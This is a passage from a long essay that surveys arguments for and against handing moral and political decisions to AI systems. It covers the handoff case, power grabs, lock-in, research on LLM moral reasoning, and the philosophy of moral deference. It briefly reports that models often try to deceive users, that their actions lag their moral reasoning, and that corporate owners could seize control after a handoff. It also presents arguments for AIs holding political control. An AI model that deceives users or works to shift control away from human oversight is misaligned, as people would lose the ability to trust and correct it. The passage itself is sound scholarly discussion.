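A handoff that meets these conditions could happen gradually, just as the next generation ends up running society without anyone deciding to transfer it. The essay's favoured route is to give political and economic rights to digital minds, meaning AIs whose welfare matters morally. They could become so numerous that they would make nearly every decision. People would still face some definite choices along the way, such as whether to let AIs control the legal system.

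One reader on Forethought's site asked why an AI aligned with human values would ever endorse a morality different from ours, and whether it would still be aligned if it did. Such an AI could still be aligned if its makers intended it to pursue moral inquiry wherever that leads, but its alignment would be much harder to check. If it said that humanity had been badly wrong about something, it could have made a discovery or malfunctioned, and people would have to work out which without already knowing whether it was right.

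### Why not keep the values we have?

An AI that preserved the values of ancient Egypt would have been a disaster. Every earlier society seems to have made terrible moral mistakes, such as slavery, needless wars or torture, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to have stopped. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that our neglect of wild animals is a current example. They make up nearly all sentient beings, many of them suffer, and most people have never considered whether this matters. Digital minds may be the next example. If people can build conscious software, they could build a great deal of it and treat it badly.

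The essay also holds that a society could lose almost everything of value by answering some moral questions wrongly. Its main example is population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds containing different people. Totalism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare. A critical-level theory subtracts a fixed threshold from each person's welfare before adding up the results, so adding a happy life below the threshold makes the world worse.

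Suppose the threshold is 5, and the same resources could support either a million people with a welfare of 1 or a thousand people with a welfare of 10. Under totalism, the worlds score 1,000,000 and 10,000, so choosing the smaller population loses 99 per cent of the possible value. Under the critical-level theory, the million people score 1,000,000 × (1 − 5) = −4,000,000, and the thousand score 1,000 × (10 − 5) = 5,000, so the world that totalists would choose is worse than an empty one. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades without agreeing.

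### Three kinds of future

William MacAskill (2025) had already argued in *Better Futures* that a civilisation could avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of what is possible. Bentham's Bulldog divides possible futures into three kinds. In an optimal world, the right values direct everything. In a compromise world, the plan is a bargain among reasonable moral theories. For example, if half of humanity would become totalists after ideal reflection, totalists would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament of theories. In an unguided world, nobody steers towards any particular values, which is much like the situation now.

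The author guesses that a compromise world would have less than 10 per cent of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10 per cent of the value of a compromise world. The author also guesses that a handoff done correctly would probably bring about the optimal world if there are moral facts and the compromise world if there aren't, while keeping humans in charge would leave the future unguided.

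This argument depends mostly on the guesses. If success is worth 100 and an unguided world is worth 1, a handoff with a 2 per cent chance of success has an expected value of 2 even if every failure produces a worthless future, so it beats not handing off. Someone who thought that people muddling through would achieve half of what is possible would want better than even odds. A failed handoff might also be far worse than worthless if it filled space with suffering, and then even the favourable guesses might not justify handing off.

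### What depends on moral facts and on the far future

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. The essay leans towards this view but has a fallback in case it is wrong. Its author approves of Anthropic's published hopes for Claude, which also include a fallback. Anthropic hopes Claude will follow the true universal ethics if there is one, and otherwise whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions develop.

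The arguments from speed and from skill with facts don't depend on realism, and neither does part of the argument from moral error, since people often fail by their own standards. Without realism, it would be much harder to defend the jump from a compromise world to an optimal one, or the hope that clever AIs will converge on the same answers because those answers are true. The fallback also requires somebody to decide which theories count as reasonable and what "ideal reflection" means, and different choices would give the parliament different members. A reader who had voted for Brexit, and had heard many wrong explanations of why, doubted that the data needed to work out people's values exist.

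Almost everything at stake lies in the far future. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. Even if the chance of such a future were one in a million, the expected number would be 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁹, or a billion digital minds per person, and the interests of the people now alive would be tiny by comparison.

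The same large numbers can also be used to argue against a handoff. If a botched handoff added one chance in a million of ruining that future, the expected loss would be just as vast. The numbers make mistakes worse whether or not we hand over decisions, so the choice depends on whether a handoff makes a good future more likely. A reader who cares mainly about the next century, or who doubts that software can be conscious, is left with the claims about virtue, intelligence and speed, and should give more weight to what living people would lose.

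### Would people lose their say?

One objection is that rule by AI might seem no better than rule by a kind dictator, which most people oppose. Bentham's Bulldog replies that refusing to hand over decisions could disenfranchise far more beings than handing them over, because humans can only keep control of a world full of digital minds by denying those minds political rights. People could also keep the solar system and a generous share of resources while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe, which few people have plans for.

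The essay also questions how much it matters that people have a say in decisions. Voters already delegate to representatives, children can't vote, and few people think the public must have a say in which cancer drugs to develop. Democracy may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions, in which case an AI that made better ones would remove the reason for it.

The comparison with representatives is the weakest part of this reply, because voters can remove a representative. They could also remove an elected AI, a possibility the author discusses under the name "President Claude" in an interview on Forethought's podcast. But if digital minds outnumber people a billion to one, even a majority of humans could not remove anyone. The argument about digital minds is stronger, because anyone who thinks these minds could be conscious, and should have political rights if they are, will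 find it hard to explain why humans should keep permanent control.

### Would anyone want the result?

A committed environmentalist may want to protect forests rather than promote "whatever turns out to be good". If reflective AIs concluded that forests don't matter, the environmentalist might reasonably refuse to follow them.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that values will drift anyway. Over a very long time, either someone locks in present values, which would be frightening, or values change, and without guidance those that are best at spreading will prevail. A strange future is therefore not a drawback specific to a handoff. The author adds that dividing up space would let familiar values govern the region around Earth. A more philosophical reply is that if you would refuse a drink if you knew more about it, you have a reason to refuse it now, and likewise, if you would care about something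 after ideal reflection, you already have a reason to care about it.

One reader had an AI write a critique, which identified a gap in the comparison. Learning that a drink is poisoned changes what you do because you already wanted to stay alive, but moral reflection might change what you want. A moral realist can say that the new aim is the correct one, so this reply works much better if there are moral facts.

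In *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), Stefan Torges, a researcher at Forethought, separates learning, which AI can speed up, from becoming a person with different values, which takes experience and choice. People who hand the decision to an AI must still choose which AI to hand it to. One might serve the values they would hold after thousands of years of reflection, another the moral facts, whether or not people like them, and another the values they hold today. An AI can predict which of these they would pick, but Torges argues that the prediction doesn't establish which is right.

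Others fear that reflection would remove the inconsistencies of ordinary morality and end in a consistent but repellent system. The essay replies that if reason requires consistency, people should welcome the pressure towards it, and if it doesn't, AIs that are good at philosophy will recognise this and won't be pushed towards consistency. The second claim seems hasty, because training could make an AI favour consistency whether or not it is a virtue in ethics.

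### Power grabs

If AIs are going to run the world, ambitious people will try to control them. To prevent this, Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project to build the governing systems, or tight rules, like those on nuclear weapons, about who may build advanced AI. Governments could also require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before it takes effect, while human and AI investigators check for collusion.

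Readers weren't satisfied, and one pointed out that an AI's owner can rewrite its mind, which nobody can do to a human official. A company might give its AIs political rights and then mass-produce voters. The author replied that AIs controlled by a corporation presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and so wouldn't qualify. The reader reasonably answered that the company could build virtuous AIs, wait for the handoff and then use its access to seize control of every institution at once. All six conditions concern what the AI is like, so none of them covers who can change it afterwards. Requiring several models to agree would help, though less if one conspiracy could reach all of them.

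### Lock-in

A handoff might be impossible to undo, which seems a reason to wait until people are very sure. Bentham's Bulldog argues that human control is not the safer starting point, because humans have also kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. An early handoff should ideally include a legal way for people to take power back, something like a constitutional convention, and developers should train AIs to worry about lock-in.

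Even by the legal route, people who had given up power could recover it only if the AIs cooperated. If they kept power for now, they could still hand it over later. That favours waiting, unless the delay is itself dangerous, as it would be if humans were about to make something terrible permanent.

### Why not decide together?

Bentham's Bulldog supports a compromise in which AI advises and people decide, but only for a time. For some years, a chess player working with a computer could beat a stronger computer playing alone, and politics may pass through a similar stage. After that, giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen, the strongest chess player of recent times.

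People might also ignore the advice that matters most. Many conclude that eating meat is wrong but keep eating it. People correct the errors they don't mind correcting, so the advice left for an AI to give would tend to be about the errors they are most attached to. Human approval could also be too slow.

The comparison with Carlsen assumes that the AI has already proved to be the better judge. Carlsen has proved his skill by winning games, but moral disputes have no clear results that could prove an AI's judgement in the same way. A veto over the AI may therefore be sensible, even if it would be foolish to overrule a proven expert. The point about inconvenient advice is harder to answer, because it would still apply if everyone agreed that the adviser was right.

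### How well language models reason about morals

In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. The author gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Both are personal judgements, but researchers have begun to test the models.

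The existing tests are mostly too easy. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that almost all used scenarios in which the writer had already picked out the facts that matter. By their count, only one paper tested moral sensitivity, their term for the ability to find those facts in raw information.

The same group tested this in two experiments with six language models, reported in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026). In each, the models and members of the public answered five questions about 12 scenarios: which features matter morally, how much each one matters, why, what to conclude, and what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs. A statistical model turned the comparisons into a score β for each language model, with the public's score fixed at zero. A language model's answer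 beats the public's with probability 1/(1 + e^−β), so a score of 0.33 means winning about 58 per cent of the time.

The first experiment took its scenarios from published collections. No model did clearly worse than the public on any question, and several did better. The second experiment added answers from professional moral philosophers and used new scenarios, adapted from an unpublished collection of everyday stories, with loaded language removed and the relevant features buried among irrelevant ones. The table shows how often each contestant would beat the public at identifying what matters morally.

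| Contestant | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Philosophers | Not included | No clear difference |

On the new scenarios, Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. No model was clearly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions, and Gemini was better at spotting missing information. Familiar scenarios had evidently made the models look more capable than they were, but the drop was moderate, and half the models still matched the public at identifying what matters.

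For each scenario, Kilov and colleagues used the best of several answers from the public, so the models were compared with responses that were better than average. But the models' polished style may have swayed the judges. The scenarios were all dilemmas between individuals, which are very different from governing, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations ago. Later work is more favourable to AI. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when frontier models list what an analysis of a moral case should cover, they include 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations on lists written by humans.

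The essay's first premise was about virtue, however, and a model can reason well about morality without being virtuous. Snoswell and colleagues think that models understand morality far better than they practise it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that nearly all their justifications fell in the two highest stages of a standard scale of moral development, but some models then chose actions typical of a much lower stage. Even enthusiasts accept a gap of this kind. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 debate, the AI safety researcher Davidad claims that recent models have grasped what it is to be good but often try to deceive their users. The other debater thinks that neither people nor models have grasped it, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how someone asks.

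### Recognising a better philosopher

Somebody would have to confirm that an AI had become wiser than its examiners. Bentham's Bulldog proposes doing this in stages. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would train the AIs until they reasoned somewhat better than the graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as many readers of a great philosopher can.

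The researcher Carl Shulman proposes another plan, in which developers would train many superintelligent AIs with different habits of reasoning, such as giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test which habits work best in mathematics, forecasting and other fields where someone can check the answers, then ask the AIs with those habits the moral questions. Humans would not have to grade moral philosophy, but habits that work in physics may not carry over to ethics, because an AI could reason perfectly from bad starting intuitions and never discover the error.

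One reader doubted that an AI, which has no body and doesn't face death, could appreciate what is at stake in moral decisions. Weizenbaum had a similar worry. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs learn human intuitions from human writing, and that if consciousness turns out to be necessary, people should give these decisions to conscious AIs.

The experiments give some reason to doubt the ladder. Kilov's judges saw no advantage in the professional philosophers' answers. Either training in philosophy doesn't improve everyday moral reasoning, which would make philosophical aptitude a questionable qualification for power, or it does and ordinary people can't tell. Expert graders might do better than those judges, but Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the author for Forethought, doubted that AIs grading their successors would work as well as the plan needs. The interview also covered the danger that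 graders will mark down conclusions they find weird. An AI trained that way would learn to share its graders' moral blind spots, which the handoff was supposed to correct.

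## The case for human deliberation: understanding and practical wisdom

Even if AI systems answered moral questions better than people, some philosophers would still want people to work out the answers for themselves. Like Weizenbaum, they don't think better results would settle the matter. Some hold that using one's judgement is part of living well. Others argue that a person who merely follows a correct verdict doesn't understand it, and still others that people become who they are by choosing.

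### Judgement as part of a good life

Aristotle used the word *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the trained capacity to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. Someone who gets a call asking for money for the orphans of police officers has to judge quickly whether the appeal is genuine, what they can afford this month and which other causes need the money. A person who gives the right amount for the right reasons is generous, one who never gives is stingy, and one who gives away their rent money is reckless. Aristotle thought people become generous by making many such judgements, much as they learn an instrument by playing it.

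The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman use this account to warn against letting AI take over everyday decisions, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang 2026) lays out the Aristotelian part in numbered steps. With the claim about AI added, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Human beings flourish by doing well what is distinctive of them, which is to reason, and practical wisdom is a crucial part of reasoning.
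2. People acquire practical wisdom and the virtues by exercising judgement repeatedly.
3. Exercising the virtues is part of what happiness is, as well as a way of getting it.
4. AI is taking over many of the decisions in which people exercise judgement.
5. So AI takes away part of a good human life, even when its decisions are fairer than people's.

The third premise implies that practice matters for more than training. A pill that made people wise could replace the training, but a wise person who never had to judge anything would leave that wisdom unused, like a pianist who never played.

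Eisikovits and Feldman's main example is Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence and let him out during the day to work. He served his sentence and found another job. But the prosecution appealed, a higher court required the minimum, and Forer imposed it and resigned. Eisikovits and Feldman think that sentencing rules, like algorithms, leave officials little to judge, and that this demoralises them even if the decisions are good.

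Forer's case supports the argument for human deliberation less than it seems to. Forer's sentence seems to have been better than the one the law required, so the resignation may have been a protest against a bad result. A cleaner test would be a judge who resigned because a machine kept getting the sentence right. Some judges might well do that, but it is harder to feel that anyone else would have lost much.

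Many philosophers also doubt that human beings have a function at all, in the way that an eye or a carpenter has one. Others think happiness is just pleasure, or getting what one wants. Eisikovits and Feldman acknowledge these difficulties and rely in the end on a more modest claim, that people value their ability to judge, not only outcomes. If so, a society should weigh the loss of judgement against fairer decisions, and the loss could turn out to be worth accepting.

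A loan officer replaced by a machine could still exercise judgement while raising children or running a football club. Eisikovits and Feldman reply that people are losing practice now, that a future of secure leisure depends on policies nobody has yet adopted, and that people with more free time might become passive. That is a reasonable worry about the transition, but it also suggests that a good life needs some decisions to practise on, which need not be decisions about loans.

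The Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* draws on Adam Smith, the economist and moral philosopher, to reach a similar conclusion. Smith thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial observer would see it, and that they get better at this with practice. Someone who asks a chatbot for the judgement misses that practice. The essay was written by a parent of two young children who happily uses AI to explain why the ocean is salty. But when a child asks why it's wrong to take a toy from a friend who has two, the parent would rather fumble through an answer, because the attempt teaches both of them something.

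### Knowing what is right without knowing why

Suppose you agree to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find a buyer online who would pay $300. You ask an AI system what to do. It tells you to sell to your uncle, without saying why, and you trust it and do. If the AI was correct, you have done the right thing, but you may have no idea why it was right.

The philosopher Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, sums up the account behind this. Moral understanding means grasping why an act is right or wrong, beyond knowing that it is, and Hills breaks it down into six abilities. In the case of the laptop, a seller with moral understanding can normally:

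1. follow someone else's explanation of why the laptop should go to the uncle;
2. explain this in their own words;
3. work out that they should sell to the uncle, given that they promised to;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as when they have promised to go to a birthday party and then get the chance to see their favourite band that night;
5. identify the promise as the reason, if someone tells them only that they should sell to the uncle;
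6. identify the right reason in the similar case too.

An AI can pass on a verdict in one sentence, but the abilities involved in understanding are more like knowing how to swim, which people learn by practising. Hills's argument against deference builds on this difference.

1. People who understand why an act is right can extend the reason to new cases, justify the act to others, and do it for the reasons that make it right.
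2. Doing the right thing for those reasons is a moral ideal, and typical of a virtuous person.
3. A bare verdict, even from a reliable judge, doesn't normally give anyone this understanding.
4. So people who defer on moral questions fall short of the ideal, even when they do the right thing.

Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and thought only the first one's action had moral worth. Hills imagines a shopkeeper who gives the right change because somebody said it was right. That shopkeeper means well, but is responding to the advice rather than to whatever makes cheating customers wrong. A virtuous person, by contrast, is "her own moral compass", a phrase from the 2009 paper quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*. Many people seem to share some of this unease about relying on moral advice. In *Why don't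 we trust Moral Testimony?*, Andow confirmed that people think differently about taking someone's word on moral matters and on matters of fact.

The point about new cases is weaker against deferring to AI than against deferring to a wise friend, because the AI is always available. If the seller can also ask it about the birthday party, it hardly matters in practice that they couldn't have worked out the answer alone. It would matter if the system failed or its owner changed it, and most of all if the seller never noticed that there was a moral question to ask.

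The point about justification is more convincing. Sellers who understand the reason for their decision can tell the disappointed buyer that they had already promised the laptop to someone else, and can respond if the buyer argues, while sellers who deferred to an AI can say only that it advised them to do this.

### Making oneself through choice

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argues that people make themselves through choice. One way to set out the argument is this.

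1. Nobody starts life with a finished character, and people form theirs largely through the choices they make.
2. A choice does this only if the person does the work of choosing, which means seeing what matters in the situation and deciding how much it matters.
3. Someone who adopts a machine's choice skips that work.
4. So people who hand over enough of their choices give up part of making themselves, even if the machine chooses well.

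*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai 2024) draws on an earlier paper in which Vallor says that moral action takes "considerable interpretive effort and discerning attention". Vallor also thinks that moral skill is valuable in itself, unlike map-reading, which is valuable only for getting somewhere, and that people who couldn't be just or compassionate without a machine's help would be "diminished as creatures".

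This form of the argument doesn't assume that human beings have a function. Someone might have to choose between looking after a sick parent and taking a job abroad. An AI that knew them well could perhaps predict what they would do. But they may not yet have settled which of the two they care about more, and they settle it by choosing. If they followed the prediction just because the AI had made it, they would do the same thing without having settled that question.

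A critic can reply that handing over a choice is also a choice. A nun who takes a vow of obedience gives up many decisions, but it would be strange to say she has stopped shaping her life. Many other choices, such as which home insurance to buy, do little to form anyone's character. The argument therefore applies only to some choices, and it is most convincing for those about how to live one's own life. It is a much weaker reason to let a judge decide on bail, since the judge's personal growth doesn't justify keeping a defendant in jail.

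### Deferring to doctors and wiser friends

Patients take their doctors' word every day, and nobody thinks less of them for it. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that relying on someone else's word is no different when the question is moral. A doctor who is unsure about an X-ray might ask a colleague because the colleague has seen more of them, or because the patient is a friend and hoping for good news makes it hard to read the image objectively.

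People ask for moral advice for the same reasons. In one of Sliwa's examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents to pay more than Sara's. They stand to gain if the answer is yes, so it makes sense to rely on a friend whose judgement they trust.

Hills's example of bad deference is Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat, realises that it raises moral issues, and simply accepts a friend's word that eating it is wrong. Sliwa agrees that this is disturbing, but thinks the reason is that thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, so Eleanor can't reasonably expect to find a reliable adviser. Taking one friend's word on a disputed question in economics would be just as odd. If Sliwa is right, the main objection to taking moral advice from AI is that nobody has shown it to be reliable on disputed questions, and better evidence could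 answer that.

Hills concedes that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. The philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, for example, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at noticing it, and who should take the word of the women who do notice. Relying on moral advice is then usually less than ideal, but not always unacceptable. Even Roger Crisp's *Moral testimony pessimism* (2014), which defends the case against relying on moral testimony, accepts that a virtuous person will sometimes rely on the views of others.

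A blog post responding to Hills, *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that a person who only defers lacks understanding, but questions whether they would gain any by ignoring reliable advice. This seems right. Students who look up the answers at the back of the book can still work out why they are correct, and will at least know when their working has gone wrong. An accurate AI could help people understand in the same way, provided they asked why its answers were correct.

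Sliwa has also questioned Hills's account of understanding. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa objects that the six abilities leave out the importance of first-hand experience. People who have been bullied may recognise bullying instantly and know how bad it is without being good at explaining why.

Deference looks more dangerous when everybody does it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, and that those who don't are free-riding on those who do. If nobody questions the authorities, nobody will notice when they are wrong. Bad advice from an AI may also affect millions of people, while bad advice from a friend affects only a few. So even people who care only about outcomes have a reason to want many others to keep deliberating.

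### When other people bear the cost

Deliberation is harder to defend when its mistakes harm someone other than the person deliberating. Suppose an official who decides benefit claims gets 85 per cent of them right, and an AI system would get 95 per cent right. Out of 1,000 claims, the official would make 150 mistakes and the system 50, so 100 more people would get a wrong decision in order for the official to practise judging.

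Eisikovits and Feldman raise this objection themselves and call it powerful. Perhaps the virtuous thing for the official to do is to step aside. The Cosmos Institute essay opposes deferring to AI on moral questions, but it also puts the objection fairly: if algorithms really do better, refusing to defer "starts to look like negligence".

Hills's account doesn't require the official to keep deciding the claims on their own judgement. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but it doesn't follow that everyone should try to have just one, because some people would then drink the bottle. Similarly, a virtuous official would decide the claims well and from understanding, but an official who can't do this may have to follow someone, or something, that gets them right.

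Still, medicine already accepts this trade-off to some extent. Hospitals let junior doctors treat patients, under supervision and starting with easier cases, because otherwise there would eventually be no senior doctors. A society that wanted people to keep their judgement could likewise reserve some decisions for people to practise on, preferably ones where mistakes are minor or the person deciding bears the consequences.

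### What people do with moral advice from AI

Whether moral advice from AI helps people to understand depends largely on whether they weigh the reasons or simply adopt the verdict. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this with three UK studies of everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the advice.

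In the opening study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. The advice always favoured either the selfish option or the altruistic one, and was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The label made no detectable difference, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

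The next study recorded 490 people's answers to a dilemma before and after the advice. In between, they asked an AI system about other problems, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to be useful to some of them and useless to the rest. It told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. People rated the useless version about 71 points lower for quality. Yet when both versions gave the same sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma, the researchers found no difference in how far people followed it. Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points, counting moves in either direction. Selfish advice changed answers more than altruistic advice did, by 22.2 points against 14.8.

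The last study, with 663 people, used only selfish advice and varied the reasons. Some people read good reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for education. Others read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma. The rest read nonsensical reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

The good reasons persuaded people no more than the bare recommendation did. Across those two groups, the average answer moved 8.4 points towards the selfish option, a medium effect by the usual conventions (partial η² = 0.13). The absurd reasons backfired, moving people 6.9 points towards the altruistic option, the same distance that the bare recommendation moved people towards the selfish one.

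Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. Most participants, however, said the AI hadn't affected their answers. Sebastian Krügel's team independently found that adding a justification didn't make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive in a dilemma about sacrificing someone's life.

Calling this deference requires some caution. Even the bare version's summary mentioned the $300 offer, the main reason for selling online, so people may have reconsidered and changed their own minds. The study had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between groups, and could easily have missed a smaller one. Participants also had nothing at stake, since the scenario was hypothetical. Still, the results count against the hope that an AI can produce understanding just by attaching good reasons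 to its verdicts.

### An AI that asks questions

If people accept an AI's verdict and ignore its reasons, one remedy is for the AI to withhold the verdict. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai contrast authority machines, which tell users what to do, with inspiration machines, which help users see for themselves what to do.

They favour a "Socratic" adviser, which the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020. It would supply relevant facts, point out vague terms and contradictions, and ask questions such as "What makes you think that?" and "Why do you think this is the best reason?" In the laptop example, it might ask what the uncle was entitled to expect and how the seller would feel if the uncle had backed out after finding a cheaper one, but the seller would still have to decide.

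A questioner doesn't have to be a moral expert. In one of their examples, a biologist named Sonja has a colleague who always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises she has made a mistake. She doesn't have to trust the colleague, because she can check for herself. A Socratic AI would therefore largely avoid the problem of how people could recognise a better moral philosopher than themselves.

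It would be hard to build a question-asking assistant that people used as intended. Users have to take its questions seriously without treating it as an authority, and many people want an assistant to make choices easier, not to confront them with their inconsistencies. A question can also imply a verdict, as when an AI asks whether you're sure you want the steak instead of the vegan pizza. Even neutral questions can steer users, since whoever picks the questions decides what users will think about. Landes, Francis and Everett didn't test questions, so it remains open whether people would think harder or just try to guess the expected answer.

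### Whether AI could train practical wisdom

Yang goes further and argues that working with AI could improve people's practical wisdom. Yang considers artificial moral agents, which would choose their own ethical standards and act on them in new situations without human guidance. Yang thinks such systems could learn to deliberate. But without consciousness they would feel no fear, shame or pity, so they couldn't fully grasp what matters morally, and blaming them would be like kicking a rock that had rolled downhill and hurt someone. People would remain responsible for what they did on the machine's advice, which gives them a reason to heed it, considering it carefully but making the decision themselves, instead of deferring to it. Yang takes this distinction from the philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku.

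Yang imagines a hospital committee deciding who should receive an organ. The machine compiles the medical data, calculates each patient's chance of survival and finds similar past cases. This leaves the members more time for hard questions, such as how to weigh length of life against its quality. When the machine's conclusion differs from theirs, they have to examine its reasoning and their own. They learn something if it was right and get practice if they find its mistake.

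Yang also argues that people should stay in charge because errors compound. If a machine gets each ethical judgement right 95 per cent of the time, and a problem requires ten of them, it will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). But a person who is right 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time, so the argument supports relying on whichever of the two makes fewer errors.

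The claim about training depends on responsibility keeping people engaged. Yang admits that technology tempts people to be passive, as when a tired person watches television although a walk would do them more good. But Yang replies that moral decisions usually have higher stakes. That may be too hopeful, because the recruiters and credit officers in Bader's account were also answerable for their decisions and still tended to approve what the system gave them.

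Yang also accepts that some of the routine work may be good training. Children should therefore not rely heavily on these systems, while adults could go back to doing the work themselves whenever they felt out of practice, though they might not notice in time. The hospital committee has a more immediate problem, because its members can learn from disagreeing with the machine only if they form their own view before reading its answer.

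## The case for combining human and machine judgement

When a hospital committee and a machine disagree about who should get an organ, the committee can drop one answer or let both count. Advocates of combination want both to count. They hold what philosophers call the total evidence view, that people should weigh a better judge's verdict together with their own reasons. The rival view, preemption, is that the verdict should replace those reasons. Any case for combining has to answer a simple argument for preemption, even though preemption sounds less sensible.

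### The argument from track record

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the argument in 1986 with the example of deciding whether to sell some shares. A financial expert offers advice, and you know only that the expert gets such decisions right more often than you do. If you always follow the advice, you will make mistakes only as often as the expert does, but if you sometimes follow your own view instead, your rate of mistakes will be between the expert's and what it would be without the advice.

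In the 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied this to beliefs as well as actions. She argued that people who treat an authority's belief as just one reason among others will get to the truth less often. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so the argument could easily be extended to AI.

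Whether the argument works depends on which cases you decide yourself. Suppose a doctor and a machine each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 740 | 160 | 900 |
| Machine wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The doctor and the machine disagree in 220 cases. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time. The machine is right in 160 of these cases and the doctor in 60. Always following the machine gives 900 right answers, and always following the doctor gives 800. If the doctor settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, the expected number of right answers would be 850, the in-between result Raz predicted.

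But doctors don't override the machine at random. Suppose the doctor overrides it 50 times and is right in 35 of them. Each correct override removes a mistake and each wrong one adds a mistake, so the score is 900 + 35 − 15 = 920. If a share p of k overrides are correct, the score changes by k(2p − 1), so the doctor adds accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The pair could score at most 960, because both are wrong in 40 cases.

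Being right in more than half of the cases where the doctor overrules the machine is hard, because the doctor is right in only 27 per cent of all disagreements. The doctor therefore needs some sign of when to insist. In the example, the doctor insisted in 35 of the 60 disagreements where the doctor was right (58 per cent) and in 15 of the 160 where the machine was right (9 per cent). To break even, the doctor must be about 2.7 times (160/60) as likely to insist when right as when wrong. Suppose the machine improved to 980 right answers out of 1,000, while the doctor still got 800 right and could catch 15 of the machine's 20 mistakes. The doctor would be wrong in the other 195 disagreements, and the break-even ratio would rise to 13 (195/15).

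Raz's argument is sound for someone who knows only the two track records, as in his example, but not for someone who can tell which disagreements are justified.

Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose sending home a patient with a heart attack is ten times worse than admitting a healthy one. A doctor should then override advice to send a patient home whenever the chance of a heart attack, p, is above one in eleven, because 10p is then greater than 1 − p. These overrides could mostly be wrong, and so reduce the number of right answers, but still do more good than harm.

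People can also use their own judgement to doubt a better judge without overruling it. Keren supports preemption in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, but thinks Raz's argument for it doesn't carry over to beliefs. An investor has to sell or not sell, whereas someone forming a belief can also suspend judgement. In the example, a doctor who accepted an answer only when the machine agreed would be wrong in 40 of 780 cases, about 5 per cent, half the machine's error rate.

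Suspending judgement leaves the 220 disputed cases without an answer, and a patient can't wait indefinitely. In practice, this would usually mean ordering another test or asking a colleague. That would beat the machine alone if it settled more than 73 per cent of the disputed cases correctly, since the machine gets 160 of the 220 right.

### Preemption and total evidence

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives a stronger argument for preemption. Experts have normally already considered whatever a layperson knows about their subject. A pupil who weighs everyday experience of time against Einstein's verdict about simultaneity is counting evidence that Einstein has already taken into account, so any departure from the verdict is probably a mistake. Grundmann compares this to seeing objects that look red and then learning that they are under a red light, after which their appearance, however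 vivid, is no longer evidence of their colour.

The philosopher Benjamin Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but rejects preemption. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), he argues that three standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system.

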